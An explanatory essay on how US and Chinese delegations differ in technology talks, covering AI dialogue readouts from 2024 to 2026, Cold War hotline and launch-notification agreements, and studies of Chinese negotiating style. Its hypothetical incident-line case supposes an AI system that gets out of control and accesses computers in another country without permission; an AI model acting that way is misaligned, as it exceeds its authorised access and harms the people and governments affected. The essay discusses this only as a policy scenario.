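# Principles first or concrete steps first: how US and Chinese negotiators differ in technology talks

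## What each side wants to settle first

Over the past 15 years, American and Chinese officials have met to discuss computer hacking, nuclear weapons and, since May 2024, artificial intelligence (AI). People who follow these talks often say that Chinese delegations want to agree on general principles before discussing details, while American delegations want to start with small practical measures and postpone or skip general statements. Cold War arms control with the Soviet Union did much to shape the American approach.

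A principles-first approach means seeking agreement on general principles or framework language before discussing specific measures. A step-by-step approach means starting with narrow, practical measures and postponing or setting aside general political questions. The approaches differ in order, but not necessarily in aims. For example, two delegations may both want a hotline and accept the same principles, but disagree about which to discuss first.

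### One emergency line, two drafts

In a hypothetical case, the two governments agree to discuss an emergency phone line for AI accidents, which they could use if an AI system from one country got out of control and did damage in the other. Each delegation brings a draft to the meeting.

In the one-page Chinese draft, both governments affirm that they will treat each other with respect and as equals, that AI should serve peaceful purposes, and that neither side will use safety as a pretext for holding back the other's development. The commitment to set up a line of communication comes only in the last sentence.

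The American draft has no preamble. Two duty officers sit at each end of the line, day and night, with interpreters. A government must send a message within six hours of learning that an AI system on its territory has accessed computers in the other country without permission. The message has five fields: the time, the system, what the system did, what the sender has done to stop it, and a callback number. Both sides test the line every month.

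The Americans ask who in Beijing would answer a call about an accident. The Chinese ask what Washington would do with the information, and whether a country that reports an accident might face new sanctions for doing so. Both questions are legitimate, because a reporting threshold is hard to write without knowing what the reports are for, and a promise of respect is hard to judge without seeing what each side would do under it. But the delegations have only one morning, and they have to choose a document to work from.

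Something fairly close to this happened in New York in November 2026, when both governments sent a speaker to the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations, an American non-profit. According to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke of the historical logic of peaceful coexistence and recalled that the two presidents had agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side on the AI talks, said he wanted two things from the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen: a channel for reporting risks and an exchange of norms for testing large models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*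 (2026) lists the same two items.

The two sides also use the term "strategic stability" differently. In American usage, it means a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or racing to build arms. Chinese usage is often broader and includes political relations as a whole, as Xie's did.

Dinner speeches are weak evidence about negotiating, though. An ambassador at an anniversary is expected to talk about the whole relationship, and Bessent also spoke warmly of the friendship between the two presidents and of mutual respect. The speeches illustrate the two vocabularies but don't show which one a delegation would insist on using first in private talks.

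### Practical measures and public promises

The emergency line in the example is a confidence-building measure, a practical arrangement that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting either side's weapons. The standard case is advance notice of a missile test. Without it, a military that sees a launch has minutes to guess what it means. Brookings' *Why should America negotiate with China?*, a review of talks under three US presidents, counts the revival of mutual launch notices among the results of the Biden years. It also recommends a regular system of such notices and a direct link between the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres, which Beijing would promise not to suspend for political reasons.

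That worry has a basis, because even a staffed line with agreed formats depends on someone deciding to answer it. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises. The former US diplomat Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

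A declaratory commitment is a public promise about policy with no means of checking it. The best-known Chinese example is China's no-first-use pledge, under which it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. In the AI talks, the leading example came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, each government already thought this restraint wise, for its own reasons or for similar ones. The diplomats negotiated when and in what setting to announce it, not whether either side would comply.

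Such a promise is useful because it puts a leader on record and gives officials on both sides a sentence to cite later. But nobody outside the two governments can tell from it whether any practice has changed.

Principles-first talks do not always produce declaratory commitments, nor do step-by-step talks always produce confidence-building measures. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent, on the US side, counted a statement of principle on human involvement in military decisions among the main achievements of President Donald Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

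### What outsiders can see of the talks

The public learns about these meetings mostly from readouts, which are each government's own published summaries and may differ. The first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced two readouts and no joint statement. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, reported for the Associated Press that American officials wrote that they had raised China's "misuse of AI", while the Chinese side wrote that it had objected to American "restrictions and pressure". The restrictions included export controls on AI chips. Linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another, often begins with a grievance of this kind, though raising the grievance is not yet linkage.

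By September 2026 the two governments could publish nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and both announced a "bilateral communication channel", which they agreed to establish for serious AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese State Council expected it "in" November.

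The two sides also used different names for the technology. The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same agreement but used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Since that month, the White House has used "super intelligence" for what Chinese documents call artificial intelligence, and someone who read only the American text would think that Beijing had adopted the term too.

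The Chinese readout is sometimes the more specific one. After the May 2026 Beijing summit, Chinese officials wrote that a new trade council would discuss tariff cuts on particular products, while the White House avoided mentioning tariffs directly, as The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* noted. Readouts show what each government wants its own public to know, but they are poor evidence of what the delegations discussed first.

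Officials are not the only people who talk. Diplomats sort meetings by who attends:

- Track 1 talks are between officials.
- Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts.
- Track 2 talks are among non-officials only, such as professors, retired generals and company researchers.

Track 2 participants can suggest ideas that no official could, but they cannot commit anyone to them. Kimmel cites a count of twelve Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Official contact was much rarer. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years after Geneva without another official dialogue.

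Officials and Track 2 participants also differ in what they think is possible. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people active in Track 2 or AI safety work, to rate twelve topics for an official AI dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The sample was small and drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts, but the gap is a reason not to treat a Track 2 consensus as a forecast of what governments will sign.

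### The official talks, 2013 to 2026

- July 2013, Washington: a joint working group on cyber issues meets for the first time.
- September 2015, Washington: Barack Obama and Xi pledge not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain.
- November 2023, Washington: officials hold talks on arms control, including nuclear weapons.
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: officials hold the first government-to-government dialogue on AI.
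- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to launch a new official dialogue on AI.
- 20 September 2026: Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discuss AI alongside trade.
- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: during Xi's state visit, the two governments agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
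- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

This list omits the dialogue session due in November because its status is unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for it. A week later, after the leaders had met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still said the session was due in November.

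### Which China, which United States

"China" and "the United States" are shorthand here for particular delegations, which have changed a good deal over time. In Geneva, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, supported by the science ministry and several regulators. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from this that Beijing saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Diplomats responsible for the whole relationship might well open with principles whatever their nationality.

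Two years later, trade negotiators were handling the AI talks. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai gave a practical reason: the trade teams already met often and had a steady channel. They expected the AI talks to lean towards trade matters as a result, including export controls. The American agenda was very practical, but it still included a search for shared understanding. 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported from Hong Kong that, after the session of 20 September, Bessent described an emergency line and said he hoped to begin discussing protocols so that the two sides could reach a common view of the main AI risks.

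People on the same side also disagree. Geopolitechs quotes interviews that two American officials gave around the May 2026 summit. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he wanted some. Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University holds that cooperation must rest on three principles, as outsiders would expect of a Chinese scholar, but the first is concrete enough for an American negotiator to use as an agenda. That principle, reciprocity, consists of exchanges on incident reporting, methods of evaluating models and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

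### A weak claim and a strong one

People use the same description of Chinese and American habits to make two different claims. The weaker claim is that the mismatch slows talks because delegations spend hours, or whole rounds, deciding which kind of text to discuss. This could be true even if the mismatch never prevented an agreement.

The stronger claim, that the mismatch is the main reason AI talks end in statements, needs far stronger evidence. The talks have ended that way so far. Geneva yielded two readouts, Lima and Shenzhen each yielded a principle, and as of mid-November 2026 neither government had made public who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident. But for the claim to hold, a preference about the order of work has to matter more than other explanations, such as unequal power, export controls and the difficulty of checking compliance. If the claim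 is right, two delegations that settled on a common order of work should start producing working arrangements, even with the chip controls still in force and no inspectors in any laboratory.

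## The evidence for a Chinese principles-first habit

Both claims assume that Chinese delegations start with principles. Most of the evidence for this comes from four Americans: the political scientist Lucian Pye, the scholar and official Richard Solomon, the former army officer Alfred Wilhelm and the diplomat Chas Freeman. They published their accounts between 1982 and 1999, mostly about talks held between 1951 and 1984.

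### Four accounts and their sources

Pye's *Chinese Commercial Negotiating Style* (1982) draws on his interviews with American and Japanese business people who had experience of the China trade. These interviewees found that Chinese officials wanted a general statement of aims first and preferred to leave prices, delivery dates and other concrete arrangements until later. Americans, in Pye's view, believed that talks go best when people stick to specifics, because general statements lead to arguments about politics or philosophy.

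Solomon had much better material, because the US government opened its files to him. He had worked on the National Security Council staff from 1971 to 1976, and was later writing a study of Chinese negotiating style for RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. In *Conference on Chinese Negotiating Style* (1982), David Gries, then the national intelligence officer for East Asia, told the director of central intelligence that RAND was about halfway through this "definitive study". Alongside it, Solomon compiled a secret chronology, *U.S.-PRC Political Negotiations, 1967-1984* (1985), in which he estimated that he had seen about 95 per cent of the official American record of senior-level political talks in those years. He also drew on more than 30 interviews with former senior officials.

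Ten years later, RAND published the declassified parts of the study as *Chinese political negotiating behavior, 1967-1984* (1995). In it, Solomon divided a Chinese negotiation into four stages: opening moves, a period of assessment, an end game and implementation. Getting the other side to commit to Chinese principles was one of the opening moves. He considered the style distinctive but not unique, and saw Western and Soviet influences in it.

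Solomon gave more weight to friendship than to principles in Chinese negotiating. In an account published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, he found that Chinese officials flattered Americans they regarded as friends, made them feel obliged and froze out those who seemed less sympathetic. When President Jimmy Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was eager to normalise relations, they dragged out the talks and kept asking for more on Taiwan, a tactic Solomon called "Show Us That You Care".

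Wilhelm (1994), in *The Chinese at the Negotiating Table*, went back further, to the Korean armistice talks of 1951–53 and the ambassadors' meetings in Geneva and Warsaw that followed. He interviewed more than 40 Chinese, Japanese and Korean people, many of them current or former officials. Unlike Pye's study, which relied on American and Japanese business people, his included Chinese interviewees. Wilhelm concluded that the Chinese had a recognisable diplomatic style, "at least in negotiations with Americans". The retired ambassador U. Alexis Johnson, who had faced Chinese diplomats in Geneva in the 1950s, wrote in the preface that they did compromise. In his experience, they usually compromised over techniques, while their compromises over strategic objectives tended to be conditional and temporary.

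Freeman interpreted for President Richard Nixon in Beijing in 1972 and was the second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy there in the early 1980s. His essay in Solomon's *Chinese Negotiating Behavior* (1999), the U.S. Institute of Peace edition of the RAND study, describes which Chinese practices had changed since the original study and which had not. It is a practitioner's update and does not rest on a separate body of records.

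### From opening statement to accusation

According to Pye and Solomon, a Chinese delegation opens by proposing a few general principles, such as equality, mutual benefit or respect for sovereignty, then seeks the other side's assent, preferably in writing and from someone senior. Americans often agree quickly, because the words seem harmless and arguing over them would waste time. Once the talks reach details, the Chinese delegation compares each proposal with the agreed text and can accuse the other side of bad faith if a proposal falls short.

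Suppose an American company signs a statement that it will help to modernise Chinese industry on the basis of mutual benefit, and six months later asks for a large licence fee. The Chinese buyer can object without arguing that the fee is above the market rate. He can ask how the fee helps to modernise Chinese industry, and whether the company meant what it signed.

Pye thought that Chinese negotiators had practical reasons for starting with principles. A broad statement may contain a concession that the other side has not noticed making. An agreement on principles can also quickly become an agreement on goals, which every later arrangement then has to serve. And once a principle is signed, one side can use it to accuse the other of abandoning the spirit of the agreement.

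These reasons would appeal to a negotiator from any country, which weakens the case for explaining the habit by Chinese culture. Solomon also found that Chinese officials could accept a deal that fell short of their stated principles once they had decided they wanted it. Agreement on principles was therefore useful to them, but they did not always need it to sign.

### Taiwan in 1972 and 1982

The standard example is the Shanghai Communiqué, which the two governments issued at the end of Nixon's visit in February 1972. At an early meeting with Premier Zhou Enlai, Nixon privately set out five principles he would follow on Taiwan, the first being that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. In the public text, which was worded more cautiously, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China, and did not challenge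 that position. It named the withdrawal of all American forces from Taiwan as its ultimate objective but gave no date.

Chinese leaders later used these commitments to judge American proposals. In August 1977, Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, suggested in Beijing that some American officials might stay in Taiwan after the United States recognised the People's Republic. Deng Xiaoping, then vice premier, called this a step back from what the Nixon and Ford administrations had promised. His complaint fits the pattern closely because he judged a practical arrangement against an earlier general commitment.

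The drafting of the communiqué fits the pattern less well. In October 1971, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger brought to Beijing a conventional draft that used vague language to cover disagreements. Zhou rejected it and proposed that each side state its own views, including those the other side disliked. The final text followed his plan. The Chinese side wanted principles in the document, but not agreement for its own sake.

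In 1982 the two sides reversed their usual roles on the main point of their talks about arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing made a specific demand, a date by which the sales would end, while Washington wanted flexible wording. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress had passed three years earlier, committed the United States to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan. Gries (1982), in *Limiting Arms Sales and the Taiwan Relations Act*, advised his superiors that a limit on sales would conflict with the Act only if American drafters worded it carelessly.

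In the communiqué of 17 August 1982, the United States stated that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan. It promised that sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and said it intended to reduce them gradually, "leading over a period of time to a final resolution". The text sets a practical limit on sales but gives no date and no method of measuring quality. Beijing described peaceful reunification as a fundamental policy for which it would strive, but did not rule out using force.

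The two sides began arguing almost at once over what they had promised, and they have never stopped. President Ronald Reagan wrote in a private memorandum on the day of the communiqué that any reduction in arms sales depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. When President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992, Beijing accused the United States of violating the communiqué. Selling 150 advanced fighters is hard to reconcile with a promise of gradual reduction, but American officials could reply that the promise had always been conditional.

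In both documents, each government preferred general wording for its own commitments. The Americans avoided dates for troop withdrawals and arms sales, and the Chinese avoided a binding promise not to use force. A cultural preference for principles does not explain this very well, because the Chinese asked for the detail on arms sales.

### The dispute over Bali

In November 2022, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali and discussed principles for the relationship. At a Track 2 dialogue in May 2023, Chinese and American scholars and former officials could not agree on what had come out of the meeting. Lee and Thornton, who helped run the dialogue, describe the disagreement in *Avoiding Fatalism in U.S.-China Relations* (2023).

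The Chinese participants said the two presidents had reached agreements that Washington had failed to carry out, despite Biden's good intentions. They wanted to see progress on implementation before the two leaders had another phone call, and saw no point in discussing the same issues again. The Americans answered that there were two different readouts. In the American one, Biden had given assurances and the two sides had committed themselves to work on principles but had not yet agreed on any. They also argued that not every dialogue has to produce an agreement.

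This is close to the last step of the habit Pye described, in which one side accuses the other of not living up to the text. But in 2023 the two sides disagreed over whether they had agreed to anything. An American who thinks of a discussion of principles as a friendly preliminary may not notice that his Chinese counterpart has recorded a commitment. A Chinese official may report that a matter is settled when the other side has only agreed to discuss it.

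However, the Chinese participants asked for practical results rather than more principles, while the Americans defended open-ended talks. The evidence is also thin, because Lee and Thornton are Americans writing from their own notes and none of the participants was speaking for a government. Their report shows that informed people on each side understood Bali differently, but not what either president believed he had agreed to.

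### Reasons for caution about the American accounts

Pye, Solomon, Wilhelm and Freeman reach similar conclusions, but they knew and drew on each other's work. They may well all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. Pye taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Solomon took his doctorate, and both wrote their studies for RAND. Wilhelm thanked Solomon and Freeman for their help when he was starting out, and Freeman's essay appeared in Solomon's book.

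The evidence also reflects which talks Solomon included. He left out talks by cabinet members such as the Treasury and Commerce secretaries unless they bore on political relations, Taiwan or international security. He also left out most of the mid-level exchanges in which officials carried out their superiors' decisions. The remaining records mostly show presidents, secretaries of state and national security advisers discussing whether two hostile governments should recognise each other. We should expect such people to talk about principles. The US Treasury Secretary now speaks for Washington on AI, and Solomon's chronology is a poor guide to how Chinese officials behave with a Treasury Secretary.

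Solomon worked mainly from the English-language notes that American officials kept, and he rarely tried to check them against the notes that Chinese officials kept. He acknowledged this and also warned that some sensitive exchanges were never written down. The Chinese notes would be especially valuable for determining who agreed to which principle.

None of the four systematically compared Chinese negotiators with other people in the same position. The U.S. Institute of Peace later published books about negotiators from Russia, Japan, France, Germany, Iran and other countries, according to its *American Negotiating Behavior Translated to Chinese*. Solomon co-wrote the volume on the United States. But an author writing a book about one country's negotiating style will usually conclude that the country has a distinct style.

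The same behaviour also has simpler explanations than culture. *The Top Ten Ways That Culture Can Affect International Negotiations* (Ivey Business Journal, 2004), by the American law professor Jeswald Salacuse, reports that some experienced executives think bargaining power determines whether a party prefers general or detailed terms. In their view, the stronger party wants a detailed contract to lock in its advantage, while the weaker party wants general terms that leave it room to escape. China was much the weaker party in the 1970s, so the habit Solomon observed then might have been a sign of weakness. If so, Chinese negotiators should have wanted more detail as their country grew richer. The arms-sales talks do not fit this theory neatly either, since the weaker side asked for the date.

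Another explanation is institutional. The Council on Geostrategy (2023), a British think tank, describes Chinese negotiators as officials with a brief that someone much more senior has already decided. They may know the subject better than their superiors, but they have little or no leeway, and compromise would mean departing from their orders. An official in that position can safely repeat an approved principle but not improvise a detail such as a reporting deadline. If this explanation is right, the habit should weaken when a top leader takes part, as it did when Zhou rejected Kissinger's draft and proposed a new structure.

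Non-American accounts give the four some support. *China's Changing Approach to Strategy and Negotiations*, a study from the Indian Council of World Affairs in New Delhi, covers Chinese dealings with Britain, Korea, the United States and India from the 1800s onwards, and finds that a few key strategic principles took precedence throughout. But these are ideas that guide Chinese policy, not a text that the other side has to sign. China's border talks with India are a better match. In 2005 the two governments signed an agreement on guiding principles for settling the border, the first of three stages, to be followed by a framework and then the line itself. Twenty years later they still had no framework.

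### Surveys and experiments

Salacuse also surveyed business negotiators of twelve nationalities, asking them to rate themselves on ten traits. Two of the traits bear directly on the principles-first habit. One was whether they preferred a general or a specific agreement, and the other was whether they started with general principles (top down) or with specifics (bottom up).

In Salacuse's full results, published in 1998, about 27 per cent of the Chinese respondents preferred general agreements, compared with about 22 per cent of the Americans. Slightly more than half of each group favoured working from the top down. The two groups' answers to these questions were almost the same.

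Salacuse found much larger differences elsewhere. According to Ivey Business Journal, 45.5 per cent of both Japanese and German respondents favoured general agreements, against 11 per cent of the English. In Tufts Magazine's *A World of Difference*, he reports that 74 per cent of Indians, 70 per cent of Argentines and 67 per cent of French respondents worked from the top down, but only 33 per cent of Mexicans. If the survey is right, American negotiators are more likely to meet a principles-first approach in France or India than in China.

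But only about eleven of the survey's respondents were Chinese, which is too few to settle much. Salacuse gives the total as 310 in one article and more than 400 in the other. The Chinese figure of 27 per cent represents about three people, and if one of them had answered differently, it would have been lower than the American figure. The respondents were also describing themselves, and they were business people, who may not behave as diplomats do.

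Still, the survey gives reason to be cautious about common beliefs about Chinese negotiators. In the 2004 article, Salacuse repeats the belief that the Chinese prefer contracts in the form of general principles because they see the relationship as the essence of the deal, but he gives no Chinese figure from his survey to support it. He also repeats the belief that Chinese teams stress consensus, but reports that Chinese respondents were among the groups most in favour of a single leader. The figure in Tufts Magazine is 91 per cent, or ten people out of eleven.

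A bigger survey might not help much if researchers keep asking the same kind of question. Many of them explain negotiating behaviour with cultural dimensions, scores that place whole countries on scales such as individualism. *Lacking pluralism* (Schoen, 2020) is a critical review of this research. An American delegation cannot tell from a national score whether the people opposite are following a custom, an instruction or a plan.

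Experiments have a different weakness. In a typical one, researchers give two people the roles of buyer and seller, a list of issues and about an hour to reach a deal. The researchers have already chosen the issues and their order, so the participants cannot argue about whether principles should come first. These experiments can show how people make offers, but they provide almost no evidence about the habit that Pye and Solomon described.

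### Formulas and details

In the same year as Pye's book, the American scholars William Zartman and Maureen Berman published *The Practical Negotiator*, a general theory of negotiation based on interviews with diplomats, historical cases and experiments. They divided negotiation into three phases. The parties first diagnose the problem and decide whether it is worth negotiating. They then look for a formula, a shared idea of what the dispute is about and the terms on which they could settle it. They work out the details last.

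The best-known formula is "land for peace" in the Middle East, under which Israel would withdraw from territory it had occupied in 1967 and its neighbours would make peace with it. The formula establishes what the two sides are exchanging but leaves open which territory and when. Zartman and Berman accepted that some agreements emerge from a series of small concessions. But they thought that a formula usually came first, and that negotiators who started from details alone often ended up with details that were incompatible.

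If they were right, a Chinese delegation that wants to settle general terms before details is doing what most successful negotiators do. The American delegation's list of particulars would need explaining, although the delegation may have a formula in mind and see no reason to announce it. Soviet diplomats also liked to begin with agreements in principle, and Americans had to learn to deal with that long before they met many Chinese negotiators.

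However, a formula is more specific than many of the principles in Chinese drafts. "Land for peace" describes an exchange, whereas two governments can both accept "mutual respect" without settling anything. For the emergency line for AI accidents, a formula might be that each government tells the other about accidents and neither uses the reports as grounds for sanctions. That formula is general enough to come first, and it would answer the Chinese delegation's question about the purpose of the reports and give the Americans a basis for their reporting threshold.

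The theory explains why a delegation would want general terms early, but not why Chinese delegations so often propose terms about the whole relationship when the meeting is about something much narrower.

### How Chinese scholars describe it

Chinese scholars and diplomats told Wilhelm that China had never systematically examined its own negotiating style. Chinese scholars have since written a good deal about particular negotiations, and their accounts are often quite different from those in the American books.

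*Negotiating With Chinese Investors*, by Ma, Brett and colleagues, examines 55 large overseas investments by Chinese companies. Three of the four authors are Chinese scholars, two of them at Peking University. They describe Chinese negotiators who make tougher opening offers than Westerners do, do not assume that the other side is trustworthy, and treat harmony as important only once there is a deal. Instead of asking about the other side's priorities, these negotiators put several issues into one offer and watch what changes in the reply. They give way on what matters little to them, hold firm on what matters a lot, and expect their counterparts to do the same.

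This account describes no opening round of principles, and it contradicts the common idea that Chinese business people need a warm relationship before they can discuss terms. Although buying a foreign company is very different from discussing nuclear weapons, the comparison with Pye is relevant because he also studied business, and his conclusions from that work have since been used in advice for diplomats. If Chinese companies now start with a package of specific offers, either they have changed since 1982 or the habit of starting with principles belonged to the state trading officials whom Pye's business people met.

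*Why the US and China See Negotiations Differently* (Wei, 2019) draws on the economist Shang-Jin Wei's classes at Columbia Business School to explain a quarrel in the 2019 trade talks. The US government accused Chinese negotiators of walking back things they had already agreed to. This reversed the usual roles, since the American side was using an earlier text to allege bad faith. That text was a long draft full of specific commitments. Either side can make this accusation without a statement of principles to cite.

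In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Xu studied the 1999 agreement with the United States on China's entry to the World Trade Organization, which included detailed tariff schedules. Xu explained China's behaviour by learning, disorganised decision-making and bargaining at home. China tended to yield to American threats when its reformist leaders had finished taking over from their predecessors and when they saw trade as a solution to economic problems. On this view, an American negotiator in 1999 would have learned more from studying Beijing's domestic politics than from studying Chinese negotiating style.

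Chinese leaders have nonetheless long talked about principles in negotiation, and by a principle they often mean something a negotiator will not give up, rather than an opening statement. In March 1949, when the Communist Party was preparing to negotiate with its defeated rivals, Mao Zedong told party leaders to be firm in principle and to allow themselves whatever flexibility they needed to carry their principles out. Johnson's description of Chinese diplomats who compromised over techniques but seldom over objectives fits this meaning well. An American who takes such a principle for a pleasant preamble, and agrees to it to get on to the agenda, may have conceded the one thing his counterpart had firm orders to obtain.

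## How arms control with the Soviet Union shaped the American approach

The American habit of starting with practical measures came largely from dealing with the Soviet Union. Between 1963 and 1988 the two governments signed a series of narrow agreements to reduce the risk of accidental war, some of which still operate. American officials who want "guardrails" with China often cite them as a model. But Soviet negotiators also pressed for principles and sometimes got them. The practical measures may have resulted as much from the politics of the time as from good design.

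### Cooperation between enemies

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out much of the theory of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that two enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. If a radar operator on one side reports incoming missiles, that side's leaders have a reason to fire before they lose their own, because the report might be true. The other side's leaders know this, so they have a reason to fire early if they suspect their enemy has had a false alarm. Each side's fear of attack makes the other's more reasonable, and this could start a war.

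Any arrangement that lets one side show it is not attacking helps both sides, even if they agree on nothing else. Schelling and Halperin used "arms control" to mean all military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It did not have to reduce anyone's weapons, and it could be an informal understanding instead of a treaty.

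This explains why an American negotiator may see no need to settle political questions first. Whether small agreements lead to larger ones is a separate question. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline, President John F. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow.

### The 1963 hotline

Governments were slow to act on such ideas. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that it took the Berlin standoff of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to end years of largely symbolic disarmament talks.

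Both powers had proposed better communications between leaders before the Cuban crisis, but on different terms. According to the American history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the Soviet Union added the idea to its plan for general disarmament in July 1962 and would not separate it from the rest of the plan. In December the United States proposed several measures that the two sides could adopt together or one at a time, and six months later they adopted the communications link by itself.

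In three short paragraphs, with no preamble about peace or equality, the memorandum commits the two governments to set up the link "for use in time of emergency", keep their own ends of it working and deliver messages promptly to their leaders. The rest is a technical annex. The link was a teleprinter circuit, not a telephone, and ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side would write in its own language and supply the other with four sets of terminals and a year's spare parts. The annex also divides the cost of leasing the cable.

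The memorandum does not define an emergency. American officials had thought it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use the link. A president can decide for himself what counts as an emergency. Later agreements relied on officials to send routine notices, and because those officials needed instructions, the agreements had to be much clearer about when to send them.

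### Notices of accidents and missile launches

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and they soon discussed accidents as well as limits on missiles. According to Alberque and colleagues, Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, and joint action against attacks by third countries. Kissinger thought the proposal for joint action was aimed at China. The Americans proposed that each side notify the other of accidents, interference with warning systems and certain missile launches.

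The result was mostly the American list. Under the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, each government promised to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. It also had to tell the other immediately about:

- any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war
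- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk.

Each side also had to give advance notice of missile launches, but only those that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

In 1982 President Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union notify each other of all launches of long-range missiles from land or submarines. Moscow refused to consider such measures separately from a treaty on the weapons themselves, as it had with the hotline in 1962. This form of linkage delayed launch notices for several years.

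The deadlock eased after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Two years later the governments agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, an idea that Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted. Their working group had wanted "crisis control centres", but according to the US government's account of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the centres had no crisis management role. Staff in Washington and Moscow would exchange the notices that other agreements required, by fax over satellite links, and meet at least once a year to discuss how the system was working. The governments could add notices from new agreements to the list.

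The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) filled the remaining gap. Each side must tell the other at least 24 hours before any launch of a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. It remains valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. Because a submarine's position is secret, the notice for a launch at sea can name a whole sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area.

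The last stage of the talks went quickly. On a Sunday, the Soviet side accepted the idea of a separate agreement and supplied a draft very similar to the American one, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The foreign ministers signed the agreement two days later. They could move this fast because their negotiators had already written nearly identical procedures for the larger arms treaty, which was still unfinished.

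### Rules for ships and aircraft

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more frequent danger. During the 1960s American and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over them and pretended to attack. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low near the American aircraft carrier *Essex* off Norway. The United States had already proposed talks that spring, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970.

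According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the agreement barred captains and pilots from disrupting the other side's formations, simulating attacks, launching objects towards its ships or shining lights at their bridges. A ship watching another had to keep a safe distance, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Crews were to use recognised international signals when manoeuvring nearby, and an agreed list of extra signals for dangerous situations. The two sides would report incidents through naval attachés, hold a review every year and normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. In 1973 they added a ban on simulated attacks against non-military ships.

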